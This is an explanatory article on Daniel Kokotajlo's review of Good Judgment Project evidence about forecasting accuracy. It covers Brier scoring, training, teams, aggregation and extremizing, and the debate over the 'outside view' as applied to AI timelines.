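# Daniel Kokotajlo's review of the Good Judgment Project evidence on forecasting

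## The review and the tournament it draws on

The Good Judgment Project (GJP) was a research team that won a forecasting tournament held for the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the team. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world politics and were scored against the actual outcomes. GJP also ran experiments on its volunteers, so the tournament produced a large body of data on who forecasts well and under what conditions. In February 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo published a review of that evidence for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of human-level artificial intelligence.

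### Kokotajlo, AI Impacts and the two texts

By his own account, Kokotajlo left a PhD in philosophy to work at AI Impacts. He later worked at OpenAI and now heads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI. AI Impacts studies questions such as when human-level AI might arrive and how much notice the world would get of disruptive change. Nobody can check most of the answers for years, so a large set of forecasts that had already been checked was worth studying closely, even though they concerned elections and border clashes.

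The shorter of Kokotajlo's two texts is a reference page, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), which went online on 7 February 2019 and last changed on 17 July 2020. Superforecasters, the top 2% of GJP's volunteers in a given year, were more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary forecasters were about events 100 days away. He argues that this matters in practice because, if the same practices worked for AI, people might get 300 days of warning before an important milestone instead of 100. His argument depends heavily on that assumption, which a later section examines.

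The longer text is Kokotajlo's accompanying blog post (2019), which has the same title and 56 footnotes. He shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence, under the username kokotajlod on 15 February 2019. The copy on AI Impacts' site is dated 2 July 2019, so citations with either date refer to the same piece. Kokotajlo originally wrote that superforecasters became less accurate when researchers rounded their probabilities to the nearest 0.05. After readers objected, he added a note to both texts that the figure should be 0.1.

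Kokotajlo drew on two books by Tetlock. *Superforecasting* is the popular account of GJP, and *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports an earlier study in which Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Kokotajlo also read GJP's academic papers and the transcript of a seminar by Tetlock, and he interviewed an unnamed superforecaster. He notes where he could not trace a claim to its evidence. For instance, Tetlock writes that "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does. Kokotajlo could find neither the data behind this claim nor a working definition of the trait, and Tetlock had not answered his questions by the time he wrote the review.

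### The tournament

IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* describes the programme that included the tournament as a search for better ways to elicit, weight and combine the judgments of many analysts. Five university-based teams entered. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, reports that each team recruited its own forecasters, chose its own methods and sent its probabilities to an independent evaluator every day.

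The teams also competed against a control group. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) say in *Forecasting Tournaments* that its members worked alone and without training. The benchmark was the unweighted average of their answers. Kokotajlo counts six teams in the tournament on his reference page and five plus a control group in his blog post, so the sixth team is presumably the control group.

The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015, but the teams competed against each other only in the first two years. IARPA then stopped funding the other four groups, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, and GJP continued for two more years against control groups and intelligence analysts. Any claim about GJP's lead over its university rivals can therefore draw only on results from the first two seasons.

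Forecasters had to say, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012, or who would become president of Russia in 2012. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, count 199 questions that closed in the first two years. Most had two possible outcomes and some had three to five. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, with a range of 2 to 418 days, so Kokotajlo's description of events "more than a month but less than a year" away fits the typical question but not all of them. His superforecaster told him that the organisers picked questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. If so, they excluded questions with near-certain answers, which anyone can forecast well.

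GJP began its first year with 2,246 participants. Each had to have at least a bachelor's degree and complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Those who answered enough questions received $150 at the end of the first year and $250 at the end of the second, regardless of accuracy. The participants were educated, had time to spare and were interested in world affairs, so findings about them may not apply to everyone.

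GJP assigned its volunteers to conditions at random, which sets its data apart from an ordinary league table. In the first year there were twelve combinations of training and working arrangement. Each volunteer received training in probability, training in building scenarios, or no training. Each also worked alone, worked alone but saw how the crowd's forecasts were spread, joined a team of up to 25, or traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts on an event and the price serves as its probability. For the second year GJP took the five best performers from each combination and put these 60 people, the first superforecasters, into five elite teams. Members of GJP write in *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the team had over a million forecasts to study by the end of the four years.

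### The Brier score

The official measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. To calculate it, each possible outcome is assigned 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 2, which a forecaster gets for being completely certain of something that turns out to be false.

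Mellers and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who says an event is 90% likely, and so 10% likely not to happen. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. The second score is 81 times the first, so a confident miss worsens a forecaster's score far more than a confident hit improves it. Some later papers count only one of the two squares, which halves every score and gives a scale from 0 to 1.

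A forecaster cannot do better on this measure, on average, than by reporting an honest opinion. Suppose that the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is then

2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the forecaster. It is the penalty for misjudging the event's probability, and it is zero when p equals q. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so skill cannot reduce it.

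One way to interpret a score is to find how confident a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have to be to expect it. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if events they give a probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. If they always say p, they expect a score of 2p(1 − p). At 80% that is 0.32, which Kokotajlo places at roughly the middle of the tournament's field. At 93% it is 0.130 (he prints 0.132, a small error), close to the best individual superforecasters. Someone who says 93% but is right only 80% of the time expects 0.354, a little worse than the 0.32 they would expect if they said 80%. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores exactly 0.5. Blind guessing in GJP's first two years scored slightly higher, 0.53, because some questions had more than two answers.

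Forecasters could change their minds as often as they liked until a question closed, and GJP averaged their daily scores. If a question is open for 100 days and the event happens, a forecaster who says 60% for the first half and 90% for the second scores 0.32 on each early day and 0.02 on each later one, an average of 0.17. One who says 60% on the first day and never updates scores 0.32. Forecasters could therefore improve their scores by keeping up with the news as well as by seeing far ahead, which affects how to interpret the finding that frequent updaters were more accurate.

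### How far GJP beat the control group

The tournament's best-known result is that GJP beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and by 78% in the second, as Tetlock writes in a passage of *Superforecasting* that Kokotajlo quotes. IARPA had asked for 20% in the first year, rising to 50% by the fourth, so GJP passed the fourth-year target in its first year.

It was surprisingly hard to find out what "60% better" meant. In 2016 a reader of the discussion site LessWrong asked about it in *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, along with how many teams there had been and who was in the control group. The replies did not settle what the figure meant. Part of the confusion came from a second comparison, in which GJP did 25% to 30% better, by Tetlock's account, than a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information. Some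 readers had taken those analysts for the control group. Kokotajlo concluded from a table in one of GJP's papers that "X% better" seems to mean a Brier score X% lower.

On that reading, the margins translate roughly into levels of accuracy. Doug Lorch, the best individual of the second year, scored 0.14, more than 60% better than the control group. If the margin had been exactly 60%, the control group's score was 0.35. Someone who says 77% and is right 77% of the time scores 0.35, and someone who says 92% and is right 92% of the time scores 0.14. A score 78% below the control group's would be 0.077, which corresponds to about 96%.

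The figures are not quite consistent, however. Kokotajlo could not find GJP's score and guessed that it was about 0.13. For 0.13 to be 78% below the control group's score, the control group would have needed a score of about 0.6, which is worse than blind guessing. He also noticed that one page of *Superforecasting* seems to show Lorch beating GJP's combined forecast, which is hard to reconcile with leads of about 60% for Lorch and 78% for GJP. He called this "almost a contradiction" but did not resolve it. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so perhaps the two percentages come from different sets of questions.

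Other accounts of the same two seasons give slightly different numbers. Tetlock and colleagues put GJP's best methods 60% ahead of the control group and 40% ahead of the other teams. The government's case study gives an improvement of about 70% over the benchmark, which was more than the other four teams' improvements combined. A lead of 60% to 80% is a fair summary, and the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

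The lead was measured against the plain average of forecasts from untrained people working alone. GJP's combined forecast drew on volunteers, many of whom had training or teammates. It gave extra weight to those with good records and was then pushed towards 0 or 1, a step known as extremizing. The lead reflects the combined effect of these differences, so the contribution of any one of them has to be judged from GJP's experiments.

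### The fifteen factors

Kokotajlo's reference page opens with a list of fifteen things associated with successful forecasting. The table groups them by type and shows each one's position in his list.

| Kind | Factor and place in the list |
|---|---|
| The forecaster | Past performance in the same broad domain (1); intelligence (5); domain expertise (6); "cognitive reflection" test scores (8); "active open-mindedness" (9) |
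| Effort and working conditions | More predictions on the same question (2); deliberation time (3); collaboration on teams (4); a one-hour training module (7); practice (15) |
| Method of reasoning | Precise probabilities (11); the "outside view" (12); "Fermi-izing" (13); "Bayesian reasoning" (14) |
| Handling of the finished forecasts | Aggregation, or combining many people's forecasts into one (10) |

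A cognitive reflection test consists of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Active open-mindedness is a willingness to weigh evidence that goes against one's own beliefs. Kokotajlo uses "the outside view" here to mean estimating a probability from how often similar events happened in similar past cases. Fermi-izing means breaking a hard question into parts that are easier to estimate. Bayesian reasoning means revising a probability according to how much better the new evidence fits one hypothesis than its rival.

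Kokotajlo ordered the factors by his own judgment rather than by calculation. GJP did fit a statistical model of individual accuracy, but its variables don't include aggregation, Fermi-izing or Bayesian reasoning. On the AI Impacts page, he describes the order as "rough decreasing order of combined importance and confidence", so a factor can rank low because its effect is small or because the evidence for it is thin, and the list doesn't show which. Aggregation ranks tenth, although GJP's leaders credited their statistical methods with the largest single gain in accuracy.

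The kind of evidence also changes further down the list. GJP assigned teams and training at random. It measured intelligence and deliberation time and correlated them with accuracy. For Fermi-izing and Bayesian reasoning, Kokotajlo relies mostly on Tetlock's advice and interviews with superforecasters, and he says in the blog post that it is hard to tell how much of that advice comes from data analysis.

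The blog post won first place, worth $999, in the *EA Forum Prize* for February 2019. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which distributed the award, praised the amount of data in the post and Kokotajlo's habit of noting where the original sources left something missing or uncertain. Someone from the Good Judgment Project later told AI Impacts that he had referred to the review many times. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that he still endorsed the post, though he had come to think that one item on the list, the outside view, was doing his community more harm than good.

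## What improved accuracy: skill, training, teams and aggregation

GJP assigned training and teammates at random, so if the volunteers who got them forecast better, the training or teammates were probably the cause. For personal traits and work habits, GJP has only correlations with accuracy. The evidence from the elite teams is somewhere between these two kinds, because GJP chose the members for their results and then changed how they worked.

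### Skill

Good forecasters in one year tended to be good forecasters in the next. According to figures AI Impacts takes from *Superforecasting*, the correlation between accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters, and about 70% of superforecasters (the top 2%) kept their status. If accuracy were pure luck, the correlation would be about zero and only about 2% of superforecasters would have kept their status.

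The 70% of superforecasters who kept their status is surprisingly high given a year-to-year correlation of 0.65. If scores followed a bell curve in both years, that correlation would mean only about 27% of one year's top 2% were in the top 2% again the next year. Tetlock may have used a looser test of who kept their status. But GJP also put the superforecasters together in teams between the two measurements, and they worked much harder there. The 70% therefore probably reflects the elite teams in part, and the 0.65 is a better guide to how stable skill is.

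In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the elite teams. They studied 743 people who had forecast in both of the first two years. After the first 25 questions closed, they picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had answered about 15 questions on average. Over the remaining questions, the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart. Some of that gap must come from training and teams, since many people stayed in the same condition throughout, but a short track record clearly helped predict later accuracy.

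The same study measured how strongly various traits, conditions and habits correlated with accuracy. The table reverses the signs of the published correlations, so that a positive number means better forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Randomly assigned? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 | No |
| Deliberation time | 0.30 | No |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | Yes |
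| Raven's matrices (an intelligence test using visual patterns) | 0.23 | No |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 | No |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | Yes |
| Cognitive reflection test | 0.15 | No |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 | No |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 (not significant) | No |

Forecasters' traits alone had a multiple correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, meaning the correlation between their accuracy and the best weighted combination of their traits. The multiple correlation was 0.34 for training and teams, 0.54 for habits, and 0.64 for all of these together, which accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Mellers, Stone and colleagues calculated these correlations using the same people they fitted the model to, and they note that the correlations would be smaller in a fresh sample. A forecaster's score from the previous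 year predicts accuracy about as well as the whole model, with a correlation of 0.65.

Frequent updating, second on Kokotajlo's list, has the strongest link with accuracy in the table, but that link is also the hardest to interpret. Forecasts were scored daily, so people could improve their scores by keeping up with the news as well as through foresight. When the researchers refitted their model to each person's first forecasts only, the link with updating disappeared and the other links remained. Frequent updating is therefore a good habit for someone who can revise a forecast, but it is little help in predicting who will be right the first time.

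Updating is also the closest thing GJP measured to "perpetual beta", the trait for which Kokotajlo could find no data. In this study, the correlation for updating is about twice the one for Raven's matrices, while Tetlock claimed a factor of three for perpetual beta. But the study counted revisions, and Tetlock meant a commitment to self-improvement, so its result neither confirms nor refutes his claim.

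The figure for intelligence probably understates its importance in the general population. GJP's volunteers averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the cognitive reflection test, close to the MIT student average of 2.18, and a correlation shrinks when nearly everyone in the sample scores high. However, the correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, possibly because practice let some people catch up. Yet over the four years, veterans of earlier seasons did not score significantly better than newcomers, which fits Kokotajlo's decision to put practice last.

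### Training and teams

For the second year, GJP kept the arrangements that had worked best in the first. Outside the prediction markets and the elite teams, forecasters worked alone or in teams of up to 15, with or without training in probability. Mellers and colleagues give these average Brier scores for forecasts made at different stages of questions that were open for at least a month.

| Year 2 condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
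|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, training lowered the error score of people working alone by about 9%, and working in a team lowered the error score of untrained people by about 17%. Untrained teams did slightly better than trained ones, so the two benefits didn't add up. Over the whole year, untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else. Plausibly, teammates pass on some of what the training teaches.

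The training took about 45 minutes in the first year and never more than an hour. It taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. GJP tested it in all four years on people working alone. Trained people scored 10% better than untrained people in the first year, then 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three. The usual summary is a gain of 6% to 11%. The second year's result may understate the benefit, because some people in a comparison group had taken a different course, on building scenarios, the year before.

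In the first two years, training and teamwork had significant effects on accuracy even after Mellers and colleagues controlled for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of forecasts they made per question. These controls matter because training could have made people more diligent rather than better at judging probabilities. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.27 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.90. With daily scoring, that difference alone could produce a better average.

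These regressions make it unlikely that updating explains the whole gain, but they can't show how much of it updating explains. They use the number of updates, not their timing, so three revisions made the morning after a coup count the same as three made a month later. Training may also cause people to update more, in which case controlling for updating can distort the estimate of training's remaining effect. GJP's researchers tested whether training had an indirect benefit through extra updating, and found a significant one in the first and third years but not in the second or fourth.

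First forecasts offer a better test, because nobody has revised them yet. The links with training and teamwork remained when the 2015 model used only first forecasts. The first-week scores are weaker evidence for training, because its benefit in that week was statistically significant in the first year but not in the second, when it was significant only in the middle period. Even a first forecast can be made late, after some of the news is out. The evidence supports a modest effect of training on judgment, and some effect on effort.

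The evidence for teams is stronger. They helped in every period of both years, and *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the advantage recurred in all four years. But GJP also gave team members a website for sharing news and arguments, and lessons in criticising each other constructively, so the experiment doesn't show that any group of people told to work together would do as well. In the first year, people who worked alone but saw the spread of the crowd's forecasts scored better than those who worked alone without seeing it, but worse than teams. So part of the benefit came from knowing what others thought.

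Training and teamwork did not protect forecasters from surprises. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. This single result illustrates why GJP needed hundreds of questions to tell good forecasting from luck.

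### The elite teams

Superforecasters had by far the best scores, but their lead over ordinary teams doesn't measure how much teamwork helped them. GJP picked them because they had done well, so they would probably have done well anywhere. It then gave them excellent teammates and a flattering title. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions each, against 61. To isolate the effect of the elite teams, GJP would have had to leave a random half of its top performers where they were, which it didn't do.

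Some indirect evidence suggests that the teams helped. People chosen for outstanding results usually fall back towards the average, because some of them were lucky. With a correlation of 0.65 between years, the chosen forecasters should have lost about a third of their lead, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. Something offset the expected decline, but it could have been the discussion, the status or the extra hours. Anyone who just wants good forecasts can copy the whole arrangement without knowing which of these helped.

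Superforecasters also made finer distinctions between probabilities than ordinary forecasters did. When GJP's researchers rounded superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 0.10, accuracy fell significantly, and it fell significantly again when they rounded to the nearest 0.33. For ordinary forecasters, only rounding to the nearest 0.33 measurably reduced accuracy. Kokotajlo first thought superforecasters' distinctions were even finer. He had concluded that they were really using all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, before he corrected the smaller rounding figure from 0.05 to 0.1.

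The correction doesn't prove that the last digit is worthless. Rounding a well-calibrated forecast by an amount d adds 2d² to its expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 moves a forecast by at most 0.025, so it adds at most 0.00125, an increase that would be very hard to detect. Rounding to the nearest 0.10 can add four times as much. Kokotajlo's practical lesson that numbers are better than words such as "probably" has wider support. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 GJP forecasts and found that accuracy fell when the numbers were replaced with categories as coarse as the phrases intelligence analysts use. That held for a broad range of forecasters, not only the best.

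### Weighting and extremizing

Besides favouring people with good records, GJP's most successful method of combining forecasts gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who put in more effort. Accounts of the weights differ a little. AI Impacts cites one description that mentions track record and frequency of updating, and another that mentions intelligence and open-mindedness. The algorithm then averaged the forecasts on a scale of log odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Finally it extremized the result. If p is the combined probability, the extremized probability is

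p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

When a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. When a is greater than 1, it moves towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes about 84%.

A combined forecast can reasonably be more confident than the average of the individual forecasts, because forecasters may know different things. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each learns a different, independent fact that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, because neither forecaster knows the other's fact. If both had read the same article, however, 70% would be right and 84% would be overconfident.

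GJP members give another reason in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0, so random errors near either limit mostly push forecasts inwards, and the average is too close to 0.5. Averaging log odds largely avoids this problem but doesn't combine forecasters' separate pieces of knowledge. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found with GJP's data that simple averaging helps almost entirely by cancelling random error. More complex methods also reduced bias and made better use of information scattered across the crowd.

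Whether extremizing helps depends on the true chance of the event. If that chance is 85%, moving the forecast from 70% to 84% improves the expected Brier score from 0.30 to about 0.26. If it is 70%, the same move worsens the expected score from 0.42 to about 0.46. The break-even point is about 77%, halfway between the two forecasts.

An expert told Kokotajlo in an interview that more recent data suggested extremizing's success in the tournament had been a fluke. One would expect extremizing to improve accuracy slightly most of the time but reduce it a lot occasionally. For example, with a = 2, a forecast of 95% becomes 99.7%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves by 0.005, and if it doesn't, the score worsens by 0.18. Extremizing therefore improves the average score only if events given a 95% forecast happen more than about 97% of the time.

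Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report, however, that their algorithm beat their other methods in each of the four years. That makes a pure fluke less likely, although the years shared many forecasters and the same kind of question, and the algorithm's success isn't due to extremizing alone. Kokotajlo's expert gave no figures that would allow a direct comparison. It is more useful to worry about how *a* is chosen. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that *a* is a free parameter, and a value that suited one crowd may not suit another. People who talk to each other already share much of their information, so their forecasts should need less extremizing. This may be why aggregation algorithms helped ordinary forecasters a good deal and superforecasters very little.

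The formula also treats 50% as the neutral starting point, which is often wrong. If an event normally happens 10% of the time and a crowd says 30%, the crowd has presumably seen evidence that the event is more likely than usual. With a = 2, the formula would lower the forecast to about 16%. Later work, such as *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, describes it as better to move forecasts away from a prior probability than from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also examines when an average should be made less extreme. Extremizing is best treated as a correction whose size has to be learned from a group's past forecasts.

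### The comparison with intelligence analysts

Aggregation matters a great deal for the most quoted claim about GJP, that it beat the intelligence analysts' prediction market by 25% to 30%. AI Impacts states the claim carefully, but popular accounts turned it into a win for superforecasters over analysts. On 1 November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the "top forecasters" had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read secret intercepts.

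Leech and Yagudin (2022), of the research consultancy Arb, re-examined the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. Their main source is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. It covers 139 questions from the tournament's third year. GJP's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' market, which scored 0.23.

That is a large gap, but the two sides used different methods. GJP's figure came from a poll, with forecasts weighted and extremized. The analysts' figure came from a prediction market that apparently had little trading, which makes prices slow to reflect what traders know. GJP also ran a prediction market for its own volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of GJP's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Leech and Yagudin conclude that GJP's lead was partly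 due to its aggregation method. Nobody applied GJP's algorithm to a poll of analysts, so we don't know how much of the lead the method explains.

The comparison also favours GJP in two ways. Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing the results of about twenty, although they replied that several others came within 2% of it. Daily scoring also gave GJP's poll members a small incentive to start with probabilities that were too high on questions of the form "will this happen by a certain date?", because an early "yes" closes the question while their score is still good. The markets used a different rule without that incentive.

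The study's poll combined thousands of ordinary forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters, so it didn't test superforecasters on their own either. Leech and Yagudin had at first written that it did, as had some GJP members in print. A reader objected, and Good Judgment, the company that grew out of GJP, confirmed the poll's makeup in March 2022. The review now carries a correction.

Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then published a reply. They stand by a lead of 34.7% for GJP's best methods but concede that no data directly compare superforecasters with the analysts' market. Their indirect comparison relies on a prediction market that GJP ran for superforecasters alone in the fourth year. The company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between that market's accuracy and that of the best poll method. Since the poll method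 had beaten the analysts a year earlier, a superforecaster market might have beaten them too. This is a reasonable guess, but it combines results from different years and questions, and finding no significant difference does not show that the two methods are equally good.

It is also unclear how far the market represented expert opinion. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on government forecasting, commented on the review that analysts specialise but could trade on anything, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the rouble. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) add that the intelligence community made negligible use of such platforms in its reporting, so the market's prices were not its official judgments.

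The safest conclusion is that volunteers without access to secret information roughly matched professionals who had it when both groups traded in the same kind of ordinary market. GJP's weighted and extremized poll did considerably better than either market.

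## The outside view and Kokotajlo's change of mind

GJP's training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened. Kokotajlo made this the main lesson of his 2019 review for AI Impacts. This method, reference class forecasting, is what "outside view" originally meant. An inside view starts from the details and causes of the particular case.

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that a prime minister will lose office within a year. A forecaster taking the outside view who finds that 12 of 60 comparable prime ministers did so would start at 20%. Someone taking the inside view would look at the prime minister's majority, her health and the latest scandal.

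### The recipe

Kokotajlo drew a five-step recipe from Tetlock's account of how superforecasters work:

1. Split the question into parts that are easier to estimate, if that helps.
2. Find a base rate, the frequency of the event in similar cases, for the parts or for the whole question. Then adjust it for the details of the case, but cautiously.
3. Look for other perspectives, including on how to split the question.
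4. Repeat these steps until more work brings little improvement.
5. Combine the various models, reference classes and expert opinions into one probability.

In the prime minister's case, a forecaster might raise her estimate from 20% to 25% because of the scandal, then notice that leaders of coalitions lost office 35% of the time and settle on 30%. Forecasters who follow the recipe still use the details, but starting with the base rate limits how far a vivid detail can move their estimate.

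### The evidence in 2019

Kokotajlo concluded that AI Impacts should use the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined". The superforecaster he interviewed agreed that the outside view was perhaps the most important part of the training. The statistical evidence came from GJP's fourth year, when trained volunteers who worked alone could tick which of the training's ten principles they had used to explain a forecast. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) compared the accuracy of forecasts according to which principles the volunteers had ticked. They call reference classes "comparison classes".

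| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Select the right questions | 330 | 0.26 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| Any of the ten | 4,627 | 0.42 |
| None | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters (no boxes to tick) | 6,622 | 0.49 |

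When the researchers analysed all ten principles together, only comparison classes had a significant link to better accuracy. But the volunteers chose when to tick the box, and in a footnote to his blog post, Kokotajlo wondered whether comparison classes scored well because questions with a good reference class may be easier. Chang and colleagues similarly explain the very poor score for post-mortems by noting that people usually write one after a bad forecast.

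A small difference in difficulty would be enough to produce the gap. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect to score 0.17 on events with a true chance of about 9%, and 0.26 on events with a true chance of about 15%. If people looked for base rates mostly when an event was clearly unlikely, the whole gap could appear even if the method didn't help.

Chang and colleagues label these scores "standardized", meaning that they compare each forecast with the average for the same question. That would remove most of the effect of easy questions. But standardized scores should be centred near zero, as they are in the same paper's training results, which run from about −0.10 to +0.07. The scores in the table are all well above zero, for both trained and untrained people. They look more like ordinary Brier scores, which is how Kokotajlo read them, and if so, his worry still applies. The significance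 test also treats every explanation as independent, although one volunteer could have supplied dozens.

A result from the first year is also evidence against giving reference classes most of the credit. The course in building scenarios taught people to question assumptions, identify causes and imagine best and worst cases. It improved accuracy by 11%, about as much as the probability course that taught the outside view.

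Kokotajlo's other evidence came from *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's earlier study of forecasts that experts made between 1987 and 2003. Tetlock measured the experts' calibration and their discrimination, which is how well their probabilities separated events that happened from events that didn't. In AI Impacts' blog post, Kokotajlo wrote that many of the experts did worse than chance and all of them did worse than simple algorithms. Some of these algorithms extended the recent trend in each case. Formal statistical models did best, though Kokotajlo didn't know much about how they worked.

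Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that people often cite the study as proof of a harsher claim, that top pundits do no better than a chimp throwing darts, and accepts that claim as generally true. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that the study did not show this, and that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts did. They say experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

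The milder account is enough for Kokotajlo's purpose, because a base rate that experts struggle to beat is a sensible place to start. But the study compared algorithms with experts' judgment, not with experts who started from a base rate and adjusted it, so we can't learn from it how much adjustment is wise. Extending a trend is also a different method from counting similar cases. Kokotajlo treated both as the outside view in 2019 but listed them separately two years later, so by his later definitions some of this evidence supports extending trends rather than using reference classes.

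### Choosing the class

A forecaster who trusts base rates still has to decide which cases are similar. In 2019, Kokotajlo quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that its own set of comparable cases is the right one. Kokotajlo thought that people were usually wrong to call a geopolitical situation too unusual for base rates, but that they might be right to say this about some questions on advanced AI.

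A simple calculation, offered here as an illustration and not taken from Kokotajlo, shows how much the choice can matter. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened. It assumes that the chance is the same every year and that, at the outset, every possible value of it was equally likely. After n years without a success, the chance of another year without one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying these chances over the next m years gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one success is

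m / (n + m + 1).

Someone using the rule in 2019 to estimate the chance of advanced AI within ten years could count from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Then n is 63 and the answer is 10/74, or 14%. They could also count from 2012, when a neural network won an image recognition contest and set off the boom in deep learning. Then n is 7 and the answer is 10/18, or 56%.

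Both calculations apply the same rule to the same fact, that nobody had yet built such a system. A forecaster who prefers to start the record in 2012 has to argue that deep learning changed the odds, which is an argument about causes and therefore an inside view. The shorter record also makes the result depend more on the rule's starting assumption, which has nothing to do with AI. With no record at all, the rule gives 91% for the next ten years, so much of the 56% comes from that assumption.

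### "Taboo 'Outside View'"

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) Kokotajlo recommended that people who discuss AI forecasts stop using the term altogether. He had heard people, himself included, apply it to many different practices. Besides reference classes and trend extrapolation, his list includes:

- averaging the results of several methods, with weights chosen by intuition
- shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
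- deferring to surveys, markets or conventional wisdom
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- citing a "prior", a starting probability, that may come from nothing but intuition

He made a similar list for "inside view", which ranges from detailed causal models to trusting a few chosen experts. Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive appears on both lists.

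His main complaint was that people trust the other practices because they associate them with reference classes. For example, someone might say that a rapid AI takeover is unlikely "on the outside view". When Kokotajlo asked people what they meant by such remarks, some had a reference class and a dataset, while others only felt that the idea was too strange. GJP's evidence, though limited, supports the first approach and is irrelevant to the second.

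The original lesson was that reference classes can correct biases, because past frequencies don't depend on the forecaster's hopes. But someone who adds ten years to an estimate because they feel that AI enthusiasts expect progress too soon has chosen both the bias and the size of the correction by intuition. They may also have overlooked biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo guessed, without counting, that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

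He also objected to the common procedure of making some outside-view estimates, adding inside-view ones if people feel expert enough, and combining the two by intuition. Tetlock's advice was to start from a base rate and then adjust. The tournament evidence supports the looser procedure even less when "outside view" can mean almost anything.

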